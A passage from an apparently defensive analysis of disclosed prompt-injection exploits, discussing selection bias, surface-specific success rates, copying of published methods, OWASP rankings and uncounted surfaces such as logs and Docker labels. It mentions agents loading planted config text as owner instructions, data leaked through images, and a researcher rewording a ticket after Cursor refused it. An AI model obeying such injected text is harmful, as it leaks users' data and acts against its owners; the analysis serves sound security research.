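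The GitInject tests come closer to answering this because they delivered the same instructions both as pull request text and as a configuration file. The file usually had the higher success rate, apparently because the agent loaded it as instructions from its owner. So the surface can change the success rate, but mostly because of how much authority a particular product gives it. An average success rate for "email" or "web pages" would combine products that treat the same content very differently.

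There is a further reason why the record can't stand in for success rates. A researcher can try many wordings and publish the one that works, as Simakov did when Cursor refused her first Jira ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A researcher who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of finding a publishable exploit on a surface where each attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and is almost certain to find one where the rate is 20 per cent. The two surfaces would look nearly alike in a count of exploits, but an attacker who gets one try at each victim would succeed ten times as often on the second.

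### What a disclosed exploit does prove

A disclosed exploit, if soundly demonstrated, proves that text on a given surface could reach the model in a real product and cause a particular harm. The biases above can keep working exploits out of the record but don't invalidate the ones in it, so the safest conclusion to draw is that these attacks were possible. Entries that list several surfaces, such as "Webpage/PDF/Email", need careful reading because that conclusion covers only what the researchers tested.

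The disclosed cases are enough to plan tests. If a company's assistant reads calendar invitations, one sound demonstration against Gemini is a good reason to test invitations, even if the table has no other such case. The dates also help, because each one shows that an attack through a given surface was possible by then.

Comparisons within one type of product are also safer than comparisons across the whole record. Among coding tools, for example, repositories were the most common surface in both the table and the later sample. Restricting the comparison to coding tools removes much of the difference in the number of products and probably some of the difference in publication, since these vendors announce fixes in similar ways. Researchers' effort could still explain the result.

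Attackers may also copy what researchers publish, in which case disclosed exploits could help predict later attacks. The Cline attack is the best evidence of copying, because the attacker apparently took the method from a public repository where Khan had tested it. Fixes limit the reuse of exact exploits, but the underlying methods can still work. Leaking data through images worked against Bing Chat in 2023 and again in EchoLeak two years later. One copied attack doesn't show how common copying is, and the scans for planted text add little evidence because most of them looked for phrases that were already known.

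### Frequencies, risk and missing surfaces

The count can't show how often injections occur because it has no denominator. Estimating the share of emails that carry an injection would require examining a known number of emails, and the 36 published cases don't contain that information.

Ranking surfaces by risk would require knowing how often attackers use each one, how often they succeed and how much damage they cause. In the invented example, attackers use both surfaces equally often. If they also succeed equally often and a successful attack through surface B does twice the damage, B is twice as dangerous as A, even though A has six times as many disclosed exploits.

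Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running in OWASP's list of LLM risks, published on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Lambros and Wilson, who ranked it 12th by incidents, explain that the official list gives three-quarters of the weight to the expert vote and one quarter to the incident data. The rankings of three risks depend on the vote alone, because the data couldn't support an estimate of how many of their incidents the classifier missed.

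Lambros and Wilson's statistical model corrects each risk's count for labelling errors, which they could measure by having people check the labels. It doesn't correct for the publication factor D, because they had no data on incidents that nobody reported, a limit they acknowledge. The expert vote is partly subject to the same problem. Lambros and Wilson note that practitioners are influenced by what they have read recently, and much of that reading is presumably about published exploits.

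Surfaces with few or no cases are the easiest to misread. Memory poisoning and attacks on MCP tools, for example, barely appear in the incident data, although experts ranked both high. Even if the 32 indirect cases were a random sample of all exploits, a surface with no cases could still account for up to about 11 per cent of the total, by the Wilson interval. They aren't a random sample, so the limit could be higher.

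Some surfaces are missing from the count because no category covers them. These include error messages, application logs and output from building software containers, which are among the inputs that Nguyen and colleagues track. They also cite LogJack, a 2026 study of injections that reach debugging agents through cloud logs. Docker image labels, which carried the injection in the Ask Gordon attack, have no category either.
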